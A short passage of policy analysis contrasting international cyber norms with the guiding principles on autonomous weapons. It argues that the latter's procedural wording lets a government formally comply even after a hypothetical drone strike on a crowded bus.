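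Secrecy and consensus therefore don't prevent a text from becoming a standard that governments invoke. The records of the cyber norms and the guiding principles differ partly because cyberattacks happen constantly, while confirmed attacks by autonomous weapons are rare. Victims and security companies can also investigate an intrusion without the attacker's help. But the wording matters too, because the cyber norms describe things that states should not do, such as harming another country's computer emergency response teams. If an autonomous drone destroyed a crowded bus, the government responsible could name the commander, produce a risk assessment and say that it had considered the operational context, all of which the guiding principles recommend. Anyone accusing it of wrongdoing would have to rely on humanitarian law.
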